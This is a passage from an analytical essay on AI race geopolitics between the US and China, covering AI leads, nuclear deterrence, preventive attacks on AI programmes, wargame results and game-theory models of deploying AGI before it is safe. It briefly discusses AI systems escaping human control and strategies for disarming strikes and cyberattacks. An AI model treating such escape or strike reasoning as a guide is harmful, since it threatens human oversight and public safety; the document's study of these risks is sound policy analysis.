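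The hacking results are more relevant to h than the web design results, because breaking into well-defended computers is much closer to what a decisive advantage would require. They still show a lead of months rather than one that rivals could not close. CAISI compared only models that companies had released, so the true gap could be larger if the leader had a stronger unreleased model.

American policy is to lengthen the American lead over China. Chinese developers had been renting computing power abroad to get around limits on chip exports. A rule to stop this came into force on November 19, 2026, issued by the U.S. Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*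 (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

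OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames this and the chip curbs for delays to flagship models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. It is too early to know how much these measures will widen the gap, which Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called "narrow and fragile" in an interview with Chan and Castillo (2026) in *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

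### Is seven months enough?

A lead of seven months is decisive if the leader can do something irreversible within that time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of this. They designed it for AI systems that fight one another, but it can also represent states. Attack time is how long the leader needs, once its AI is capable enough, to prepare an attack that permanently disempowers an undefended rival. Defence time is how long the rival needs to prepare a defence once its own AI is capable enough. Lag is how far the rival is behind. The leader wins if

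**attack time < lag + defence time.**

In one example, the lag averages 60 units of time, attack averages 6 and defence averages 3, and the leader is almost certain to win. In another, the lag averages 15 and attack averages 30, while defence still averages 3, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3 percent.

With a lag of seven months, the leader wins if it can prepare its attack in less than seven months, even if the rival needs no time to prepare a defence. An attack through computer networks might be that quick. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think hacking favours the attacker when both sides invest little. If each finds one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different flaws, and the attacker can use the one the defender missed. With enough investment, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may shift to the defender. An attack that needs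 new factories takes much longer to prepare. If it takes three years, a rival seven months behind has 29 months to get ready.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that each side's AI takes the same time to mature, so that time cancels out of the formula. Chip controls make this assumption less realistic. A follower that needs twice as long for each generation falls further behind while its AI matures, which has the same effect as a longer lag.

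A bigger problem with applying the model to the United States and China is that the defender in the model can't start preparing until its own AI is ready. Both countries built nuclear weapons decades ago, so each already has a defence against conquest, and an AI lead is decisive only if the leader can take that defence away.

### Nuclear retaliation

Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that an AGI lead is unlikely to be decisive against a nuclear-armed state. In his account, nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. AGI might give a rival an enormous economy and excellent drones, but the rival would still risk its cities if it tried to overthrow a nuclear-armed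 government.

To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy the loser's weapons before the loser could use them, or stop everything it launched. A disarming strike must find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time. If there are 200 of these targets and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per target, the chance rises to 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that at least one target survives.

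These figures are invented, but a real attacker would have trouble making better estimates. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it in realistic conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. For example, it might not be able to tell a 99 percent chance from a 99.9 percent chance.

Some countermeasures are cheap for the defender. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. A government can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks and use codes printed on paper. Even if hackers disabled those systems, the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. And if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, those carrying missiles could move to Lake Superior,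 Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of the ships that hunt them.

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book on AI and nuclear war that Fearon draws on, Edward Geist makes the stronger claim that a disarming strike would require solving problems no computer can solve, however intelligent its software. To find hidden launchers, an attacker has to combine reports from many sensors and work out which ones refer to the same object, a task called sensor fusion. Ten signals from one sensor can be paired with ten from another in 3.6 million ways, and each additional sensor multiplies the possibilities by 3.6 million again. Good algorithms don't need to check every combination, but Geist argues from theoretical computer science that the versions an attacker would face are still unsolvable, because they are too complex and too much information is missing. The defender can make them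 as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

Results of this kind usually apply to exact answers in the hardest cases. An attacker might manage with a good approximation, especially if it had enough warheads to hit every place where a launcher might be. Geist's argument is therefore strongest when the attacker needs certainty and the defender has plenty of room to hide.

Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit can change course unpredictably. A shield that stopped every missile would not stop a bomb in a truck or a boat. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs past determined governments, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. American missile defence already seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered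 torpedo.

The one hypothetical AI ability that Fearon says he cannot answer is brainwashing or blackmailing the people who control the weapons. He also objects to debates in which one side may invent any power it likes for AGI. If no defence were possible against any of these powers, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to get them first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

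### The case that retaliation is less secure

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried. They expect AI to make missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and they think large numbers of autonomous weapons could destroy command centres very quickly. Even if neither capability works perfectly, a government that believes its weapons are vulnerable may keep them closer to launch and take ambiguous warnings more seriously.

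Fearon's answer relies on countermeasures, some of which are slow. A government can randomise its decisions today, but a new class of submarines takes many years to build. If a rival's AI suddenly made the old submarines easy to find, the government could face a dangerous period before it had a replacement. Fearon recognises that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation.

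Some countermeasures are also dangerous themselves. If a missile accepts no signals after launch, hackers can't redirect it, but its own commanders can't recall it either. Bombs hidden in a rival's cities would survive a first strike, but they could also go off by accident or be taken by people who would misuse them. In Schelling's terms, these measures reduce h but raise P, the chance of an attack that is in nobody's interest.

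Fearon thinks that a planned first strike would remain unlikely even if AI improved its prospects. The likelier danger, he concedes, is reciprocal fear during an intense crisis or at the start of a war, and the temptation to strike first can increase it. An example with invented payoffs shows why. Let peace be worth 1 and lasting dominance 1.5, and let the loss of several cities be worth −50, whether it follows a failed first strike or an attack by the rival. A leader who is sure that the rival will not attack should strike only if the chance of success is above 99 percent. A leader who expects an attack has much less to lose. Ellsberg's critical risk, the probability of a rival's attack above which striking first is the better choice, falls steeply as the first strike improves:

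| Chance that a first strike succeeds | Expected value of striking first | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −24.25 | 50% |
| 90% | −3.65 | 9% |
| 95% | −1.08 | 4% |

Suppose that AI raises the chance that a disarming first strike succeeds from 50 to 90 percent. Striking first would still be a terrible idea in peacetime, but in a crisis, a 10 percent suspicion that the other side is about to strike would now be enough to justify it. Even if Fearon is right that AGI will never make a disarming strike reliable, AGI could still make nuclear war more likely.

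### Dominance without an attack

Nuclear weapons are good at deterring invasion or an attempt to overthrow the government, but much less useful against a rival that becomes dominant a little at a time. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting some risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. But a state will not accept much risk of nuclear war to stop a small gain by its rival.

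Suppose that a state values its independence at 100 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It could reasonably accept a 10 percent risk of war to save its independence, but only a 0.2 percent risk to avoid losing 2. A rival that takes 2 at a time could take everything in fifty steps. In theory, the victim could respond to each step by running a 0.2 percent risk of war, which would add up to almost 10 percent. But governments cannot control risk so precisely, and they would also have to notice each step and agree that it was hostile.

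Many of the steps might not be hostile acts. A rival's economy might grow faster, or other countries might come to depend on its software, and no government would fire missiles over either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention drone attacks that cause havoc without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. Fearon replies that even a vast economic lead does not let a country seize much territory from a nuclear-armed state, which seems right. But a state can keep its territory and still lose control of its economy or its politics. Fearon himself expects AGI to make it easier to spread distrust and undermine a society's ability to act together, which a nuclear arsenal cannot prevent.

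### AI capacity that survives an attack

A state might also try to use AI to deter attack, by hiding a copy of its best model and enough chips to run it. The model is easy to hide because it fits on ordinary storage drives. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and distributed training to make them less necessary eventually.

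A state whose AI survived could threaten to rebuild, keep its own networks running, and hit back at the attacker's. Whether retaliation would hurt depends on how good the attacker's AI is, which is the main difference from a nuclear second strike. A missile from a surviving submarine can destroy a city however many missiles the attacker has left, but an AI that is a year behind may look for flaws in the attacker's software that a better AI has already fixed. Kimi K3 gives some idea of what a lagging system can do. It completed the simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended organisations if it already had access to their networks. Such attacks would fall far short of unacceptable damage to a great power.

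Another difficulty is proving what a hidden AI can do without giving something away. This is easier with submarines, because an enemy can know roughly how many a country has, and what their missiles would do, without knowing where they are. But if a government demonstrates its AI's power by breaking into a rival's network, the rival learns which flaw to fix.

Hidden AI may be more useful for creating doubt. Fearon observes that when each side might have penetrated the other's military systems, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work, and he thinks this could be a mild force for peace. Such doubt lowers the expected gain from attacking, as in Schelling's footnote on failed surprise. But this helps only if the side ahead in AI also has doubts, and a government with far better AI might be sure it had found every intruder.

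### Catching up

If a loser can catch up quickly, the winner's advantage will be brief, and there is less to gain from using it. The ability to catch up lets the loser threaten to recover lost ground, but not to punish an attack. That threat fails if the winner can complete an attack first. A country seven months behind could not catch up in time to stop an attack that takes a week to prepare. Catching up is most useful against a rival that gains dominance gradually, because slow progress leaves time to copy it. This is also the case in which nuclear weapons are least useful.

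Catching up also depends partly on the leader. A country's submarines work without its enemy's cooperation, but Chinese developers who distil American models need access to those models, and those who rent American chips abroad need access to the chips. In November 2026, the United States and its companies were restricting both. Theft doesn't require the leader's permission, but it does depend on the leader's security staying poor. Sabotage, which some strategists propose as a substitute for retaliation, would depend less on what the leader allows.

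If a rival might catch up, the leader also has more incentive to use its advantage while it lasts. Export controls might weaken that incentive by making the lead last longer, but they would also make the follower more afraid of losing and give it more reason to act before the race is over.

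## The incentive to attack a rival's AI programme

A country that is losing the AI race might attack the leader's programme before the leader can finish. The motive would usually be preventive, because the attacker would fear what the leader could do in a year or two with the model it is training, rather than fearing an imminent attack.

But preventive fear can become preemptive. If the leader learns that the laggard is considering sabotage, it has a reason to disable the saboteurs before they act. The laggard can foresee this, so it has a reason to act sooner than planned. Like Schelling's householder and burglar, each now expects an attack soon, perhaps within days, although the quarrel began over something that might happen years later.

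Most of the likely targets belong to companies, but that may not protect them from attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. They consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Why promises do not help

War is expensive, so two countries should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. The rising country could promise to share its gains, and the declining country could promise not to attack. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that such a deal can fail even when each side knows everything about the other, because nobody can make the rising country keep its promise once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

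In an example with invented numbers, two countries share something worth 1 now and 1 in each of ten later periods, or 11 in total. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 1, a whole period's gains, from the war itself. If they wait, the declining country's chance of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 11 − 1 = 4.5 to the declining country. In return for peace, the rising country can hand over everything it has today, which is worth 1. By the next period it is much stronger, and a war would bring the declining country 0.1 × 10 = 1, even before subtracting the losses from fighting, so the rising country has little reason to concede more than that. Peace is therefore worth about 2 to the declining country, which is less than 4.5, so it attacks.

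War leaves each country with 4.5 on average. Both would have done better with a peaceful split that gave the declining country 5 and the rising country 6. But the declining country could get only 1 of its 5 today. It would have to wait for the other 4, and by then the rising country could refuse to hand them over.

If the war costs 5 instead of 1, fighting is worth only 0.5 to the declining country. It stays at peace because it can get 1 today by doing so, even though the rising country's promises are no more credible than before.

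Slowing the change also helps. Suppose the declining country's odds still end at 0.1 but fall by only 0.04 each period. If it waits one period, it can still fight at odds of 0.46, which is worth 0.46 × 10 − 1 = 3.6. Adding the 1 it receives today, waiting is worth 4.6, while fighting now is worth 4.5. Waiting is also better in every later period, so the declining country never attacks, although it ends up just as weak. AI that improved a little every year would resemble this case, while an intelligence explosion would be closer to the sudden drop.

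### What a government would weigh

War settles everything in Powell's model, but a raid on data centres would leave the rival with its army, its scientists and probably copies of its AI models. The attacker would have to consider how long the raid would delay the rival and what the rival would do next.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied three scenarios in which a government might attack a rival's AI programme and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. RAND published a version of their paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes them as saying that the variables that matter most are the shift in power that a government expects, how well an attack would work, what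 the government would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

A simple game in Patell and Guest's paper shows how some of these fit together. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage. Its adversary can start a preventive war at a cost of c, or wait and risk being "trampled", which would cost it V. If p is the chance that the leader turns aggressive once it has the advantage, the adversary holds back as long as

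**p ≤ c/V.**

Suppose losing its independence would be a loss of 100 for the adversary, a nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000, and attacking carries a 2 percent risk of nuclear war. The attack then has an expected loss of 20, so the adversary holds back if it thinks its chance of losing its independence is 20 percent or less. If attacking carries a nuclear risk above 10 percent, the adversary should not attack even if it is certain to lose its independence otherwise.

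In this game the leader is sure to gain the advantage. Patell and Guest point out that a real adversary might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, or that the leader would use it to destroy other states. If the adversary gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is only 12.5 percent. The adversary might also expect to catch up later, which makes V smaller.

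The game also assumes that a preventive war removes the threat. If an attack had only a 50 percent chance of doing so, the adversary would attack only if it put the danger above 40 percent. Governments would struggle to estimate the chance of success because they would need to know how much of the rival's progress depended on a few large sites, and how quickly the rival could recover from losing them. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres because an attacker that expects the programme to survive has less reason to try.

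An attack also has to look better than the alternatives. A laggard can keep up more safely if it can copy or steal the leader's models, or rent the leader's chips, though the American restrictions of late 2026 closed some of these options to China.

The fourth variable is whether conflict seems inevitable. A government that expects to fight its rival eventually has less to lose by fighting now. Burdette and Demelash include excessive demands as well as war in conflict. A government might expect a stronger rival to leave its territory alone but still fear that the rival would dictate terms on everything else.

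### Beliefs about AGI

According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. A government that expects AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces has time to adjust.

Clark pointed out that people who believe AI will be enormously powerful want governments to understand it, but a government that came to agree would have more reason to attack. Clark did not think keeping leaders ignorant was obviously right either. It is hard to see how anyone could do it when the companies advertise their ambitions. A government that learned the truth late might also have less time to think.

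*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the Spanish notice of a RAND analysis, explains that uncertainty could push leaders towards or away from an attack. A leader who cannot tell how bad the outcome might be may want to rule out the worst, but may also be unwilling to risk a major war over a danger of unknown size and timing.

### The leader may also attack

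Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, even though a state that is behind in the race has the more obvious motive.

Powell's argument applies both before and after the leader builds AGI, because one country faces decline in each case. Before AGI exists, the laggard expects its position to collapse when the leader finishes. Afterwards, the leader has a great deal of power that it will lose if the laggard catches up, and the laggard cannot credibly promise to be harmless once it has AGI too.

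The leader might also find it easier to decide to attack. It would already have AGI and so know its value, while the laggard would be relying on a forecast. It might have better means of attack and less fear of retaliation. But it would be in less immediate danger, and it could try to stay ahead by building better systems instead.

### A greater danger?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect a race to be much more dangerous than Burdette and Demelash do. They argue against the view that the United States should race to superintelligence. Its proponents assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what China would then do about an American project.

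If Chinese leaders thought the project could overcome their nuclear deterrent, they would see it as a threat to their state's survival. Some American statements would strengthen that impression. Katzke and Futerman cite an essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese leaders might decide that even a serious risk of war was better than waiting.

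Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without running a significant risk of such a war. Its adversaries might not realise what was at stake, but that contradicts the assumption that made racing attractive. The state might keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or its adversaries might believe they could win the race themselves. In that case they would have less reason to attack, but the race would be close and the state could easily lose.

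A full nuclear attack on the United States would be as suicidal as allowing it to win the race. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that an adversary would be more likely to use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, to try to keep the war limited. They call this a preemptive attack because it would come before the superintelligence was finished, but in the usual sense of the terms it would be preventive. The chance of keeping the war non-nuclear might make an attack more tempting.

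Timing is a problem for their argument. They say superintelligence could be decisive only if it brought a very rapid leap in military power, because other states could keep pace with gradual progress. But an adversary can attack in time only if it sees the leap coming, and its leaders would have to risk war with a nuclear power over a system that had not yet shown what it could do.

The disagreement with Burdette and Demelash is smaller than it looks. Katzke and Futerman assume that leaders believe in a decisive advantage, but do not argue that this belief is correct or widespread. Burdette and Demelash also think the danger is greatest when leaders hold this belief. The remaining dispute is over how many leaders will hold it, and whether those who do would expect an attack to work and the war to stay limited.

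Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons for and against expecting an attack on a rival's AI programme. Among the reasons against, they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as it remains theoretical, and they doubt that cyberattacks would reliably eliminate a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless".

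The first of these reasons is getting weaker, since the American president now says that whoever wins AI wins. But a president can believe that AI will decide who has the richest economy without believing it will let the winner disarm everyone else.

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed from Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. But Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and equally clear evidence about an AI would be harder to get. The AI equipment would also be in the rival's own territory, so being forced to remove it would be much more humiliating than withdrawing missiles from Cuba.

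Taiwan makes the danger more immediate. It produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Even if a government would not start a war over a data centre, it might be less willing to compromise in a war scare that also affected its chip supply.

They also worry about miscalculation. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they can count missiles and aircraft, so two rivals could both believe they had good chances of winning. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. War can occur in Powell's model without such mistakes, but they would make it more likely.

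### The historical record

Preemptive wars have been very rare. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars since 1816 that had begun mainly because one side expected the other to attack very soon, and found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Reiter thought there were so few partly because striking first does a state political harm by making it look like the aggressor.

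This count is reassuring about sudden panic, but less so about AI. It covers only wars, so it leaves out sabotage and single air raids. It also excludes wars whose motive was mainly preventive, though preventive and preemptive motives can be hard to separate. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to stop the rise of Russia, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame. On that reading, the First World War, the most famous preemptive war, was a preventive war that German leaders had disguised.

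Shifts in power do not always lead to war either. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee compares twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argues that whether they led to war depended on the declining state's military strategy. States that planned to win by manoeuvre, with a quick and decisive campaign, were likely to fight, while those that expected a war of attrition, in which each side slowly wears the other down, usually let the shift pass peacefully. This pattern held in the large majority of cases.

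The finding rests on only twelve cases, and a government that wants war may choose a strategy that makes war look easy. Still, it agrees with Powell's example, where a higher cost kept the peace. Applied to AI, the finding suggests that the most dangerous government would be one that thought it could cripple a rival's programme with a single attack. A government that expected to keep attacking for years, while the rival rebuilt and retaliated, would have more reason to look for another solution.

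The closest precedent for an attack on a great power's new technology is the attack on China's nuclear programme that American officials considered in the early 1960s but did not carry out. In 1963 President Kennedy had the diplomat Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint efforts to stop the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which would probably only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

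Soviet leaders considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack, but none followed.

An American attack on China's nuclear programme in 1964 would have done the United States fairly little harm compared with a war between today's great powers, since China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But the expected shift in power was modest, because the United States would remain far stronger after China had the bomb. In an AI race, the leader's adversaries might fear a much larger shift, and they would suffer much more harm if they tried to stop it. The American decision in 1964 shows that a government can choose to live with a rival's dangerous new technology. It is a weaker guide to what a government would do if it expected that technology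 to end its independence.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes have achieved

Some governments have attacked nuclear facilities, with mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then pursued a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Israel also destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another.

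The malware Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from a few months to about two years. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, an early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon soon put it at one to two years.

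A delay of this length is disappointing if the aim is to keep a country from ever getting the bomb, but it could matter much more in an AI race. Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months in late 2026, so an attack that set American developers back seven months would erase their lead if Chinese developers kept working. However, the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese AI, and then both countries would be delayed.

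None of the countries in these cases had nuclear weapons when other states attacked their facilities. The attackers could expect retaliation, but not the destruction of their cities. The cases show that attacks can delay a programme, and that the victim may respond by hiding its work and trying harder. They provide little evidence about whether a government would attack the AI programme of a nuclear power.

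### Simulated races

Several groups have asked people to act out a race to AGI between governments. The longest-running of these exercises is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers, mainly from Cambridge and Oxford, began to develop in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's organisers learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

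A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams are governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two are technology companies. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team chooses two policies and decides how to divide its research effort. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others chose, and they can keep some of their actions secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, partly by rolling dice. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, a full game takes four to five hours.

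The teams race to develop what the game calls radically transformative AI, which includes AGI. In "quite a few" games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from developing it. In one typical case, the teams playing China and the Chinese company Tencent launched a joint cyberattack on Google's parent company, Alphabet, hoping to halt its research or get into a position to steal the result. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Military conflict never improved the final outcome, because it destroyed computing capacity and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to hurry.

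Second-placed players usually attacked because they expected the leader's AI to end their independence. But when the leading companies neglected safety, a rival state sometimes concluded that the AI itself was the danger and used military force against it. Powell's model does not cover this motive. A promise to share power would not satisfy a government that thought the leader was about to lose control of its system.

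Countries also fought over chips. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, which led to an invasion and the seizure of Taiwan's chip factories. This set American companies back considerably. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

The facilitators noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up ordinary military power. They suggest this might be because of secrecy, since a team can see its rival's army growing but may learn about the rival's hackers only when they attack. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI while the other led in hacking, which gave the bloc that was behind in AI both a reason and the means to attack. After watching these games for years, the facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict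 over AI.

Their evidence has serious weaknesses, many of which they acknowledge. Three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, supplied the findings from memory and notes. They had filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper gives no figure for how often the runner-up attacked, only "quite a few". The facilitators also decided whether many of the players' moves succeeded, so their expectations could have influenced how the games unfolded.

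The players were not typical of governments either. Most groups came through word of mouth, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take AI's risks very seriously. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI or AI policy, or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the games more realistic. It also means that many players arrived with some of the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. The rules made transformative AI the end of the race, which gave the other players a reason to adopt those beliefs too.

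A player who attacks in a game's last turn does not have to live in the world afterwards, answer to voters or find out whether the rival will forgive the attack. Real leaders have to consider all of this, and doing so may have helped to restrain them in 1964 and 1969. Games without a known final turn might produce fewer attacks.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises use a different design. Participants advise on an acute crisis involving advanced AI, in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of these exercises with a scenario called Two Moonshots. Because participants respond to one crisis instead of playing a race through to its end, the exercises are better suited to studying how advisers reason than to predicting how a race would finish.

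## The incentive to deploy before a system is safe

A developer can also move first by launching an AI system before making it safe. If the system then escapes human control, the developer suffers along with everyone else, so the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe might make every developer careful. Several groups have modeled whether it would, and they reached different conclusions.

This line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report published in *AI & Society* in 2016. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does.

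### How the catastrophe cancels out

David Tan, a finance researcher, gives the bleakest answer in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026). Investment theory usually recommends delaying a risky and irreversible project, and delaying longer if a mistake would cost more. Tan asks whether this advice still holds when the investor's rival would suffer equally from the mistake.

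Two countries can each deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. A working AGI is worth V, and deploying it costs I. The probability that it is safe is π. If it is not, each country loses D. The follower gets a share S of the value of a working AGI, and the leader gets the rest. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

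A country wants to lead if the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is

**V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).**

Tan expects the winner to take nearly everything, which makes S roughly zero and the threshold I/π. If I is 1 and π is 0.5, a country deploys once AGI is worth more than 2, whether D is 100 or 100,000.

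Without a rival, the same country would deploy only if it expected to gain. If S is zero, that requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 102 when D is 100. When V is between 2 and 102, both countries want to deploy first even though deploying has a negative expected value. Tan calls this range the suicide region. At a V of 10, for example, the leader expects 5 − 50 − 1 = −46, and the follower expects −50. A larger D widens the region because it raises only the upper limit.

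Tan compares this race with a nuclear standoff, in which π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy and D is the cost of retaliation. A country that does not strike survives and gets 0, so its threshold for striking is also (I + (1 − π)D)/π. These are the thresholds when I is 1 and D is 100:

| Chance of success (π) | AGI race | Nuclear first strike, or AGI without a rival | AGI, counting both countries' losses |
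|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 102 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 910 | 1,810 |

A second-strike capability protects a country by lowering π for its enemy. In this example, that raises the threshold for attack from 102 to 910. In the AGI race, the same fall in π raises the threshold only from 2 to 10. The last column shows that even a developer with no rival to fear would deploy too early, because it would ignore the harm to the other country.

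Tan describes defeat as the loss of sovereignty, but in the equations a follower with no share gets 0 if the leader's AGI works, which is no worse than if nobody had built AGI. If defeat instead gives the follower a payoff of −K, the threshold falls by K. With π at 0.5 and K above 2, a country would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it just to avoid being the follower.

### What if the rival also waits?

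The follower's payoff applies when a country waits while its rival deploys immediately, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival waits too, neither country has lost and there has been no catastrophe. But the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which makes the argument for general readers, describes the alternative to racing as "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty".

Suppose that a country thinks its rival will deploy immediately with probability q, and that if neither deploys, both get 0. With S at zero, the country's threshold for deploying becomes

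**(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.**

With I and D as before, this gives:

| Chance that the rival deploys now (q) | Threshold if π is 0.5 | Threshold if π is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 10 |
| 90% | 12 | 100 |
| 50% | 52 | 460 |
| 0% | 102 | 910 |

The top row is Tan's AGI race and the bottom row is his nuclear standoff. The catastrophe drops out of a country's decision completely only when its rival is certain to deploy. If AGI is worth 10 and π is 0.5, a country should deploy only if it is more than 92 percent sure that its rival is about to deploy. As in Schelling's problem, both countries could wait safely if each trusted the other to wait.

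In Tan's nuclear standoff, a country is safe as long as it does not strike, whereas Schelling's householder might be shot while he hesitates. A government certain of an imminent nuclear attack would also face a catastrophe whatever it did, so much of the harm of war would no longer be a reason not to strike first. The contrast between nuclear weapons and AGI therefore depends heavily on how likely each country thinks its rival is to move. A second-strike capability helps keep that likelihood low, and Tan sees nothing in an AGI race that would do the same.

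Waiting can also make the eventual system safer. Tan assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research, but the threshold compares leading and following at the same moment. Suppose that each year of research halves the remaining risk, that π has reached 0.5, and that V is 10. Deploying now is worth −46 to the country. If it waits and its rival deploys a year later, π will be 0.75 and the country will get −25, so losing the race next year is better for it than winning now.

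Tan defends the model by arguing that once a race is under way, a country should assume by default that its rival is accelerating. But a rival can be accelerating and still be months away from having a system to deploy. Tan accepts that a leader who is sure of this could go back to weighing costs and benefits as usual. The danger would return near the end of the race, when a laggard that saw the leader about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system. The model therefore fits the last stage of a close race much better than the years before it.

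### Developers who trust themselves more than their rivals

The catastrophe also stops cancelling out if the countries think their systems differ in safety. A country that puts its own chance of success at π₁ and its rival's at π₂ wants to lead if V is more than

(I − D(π₁ − π₂))/π₁.

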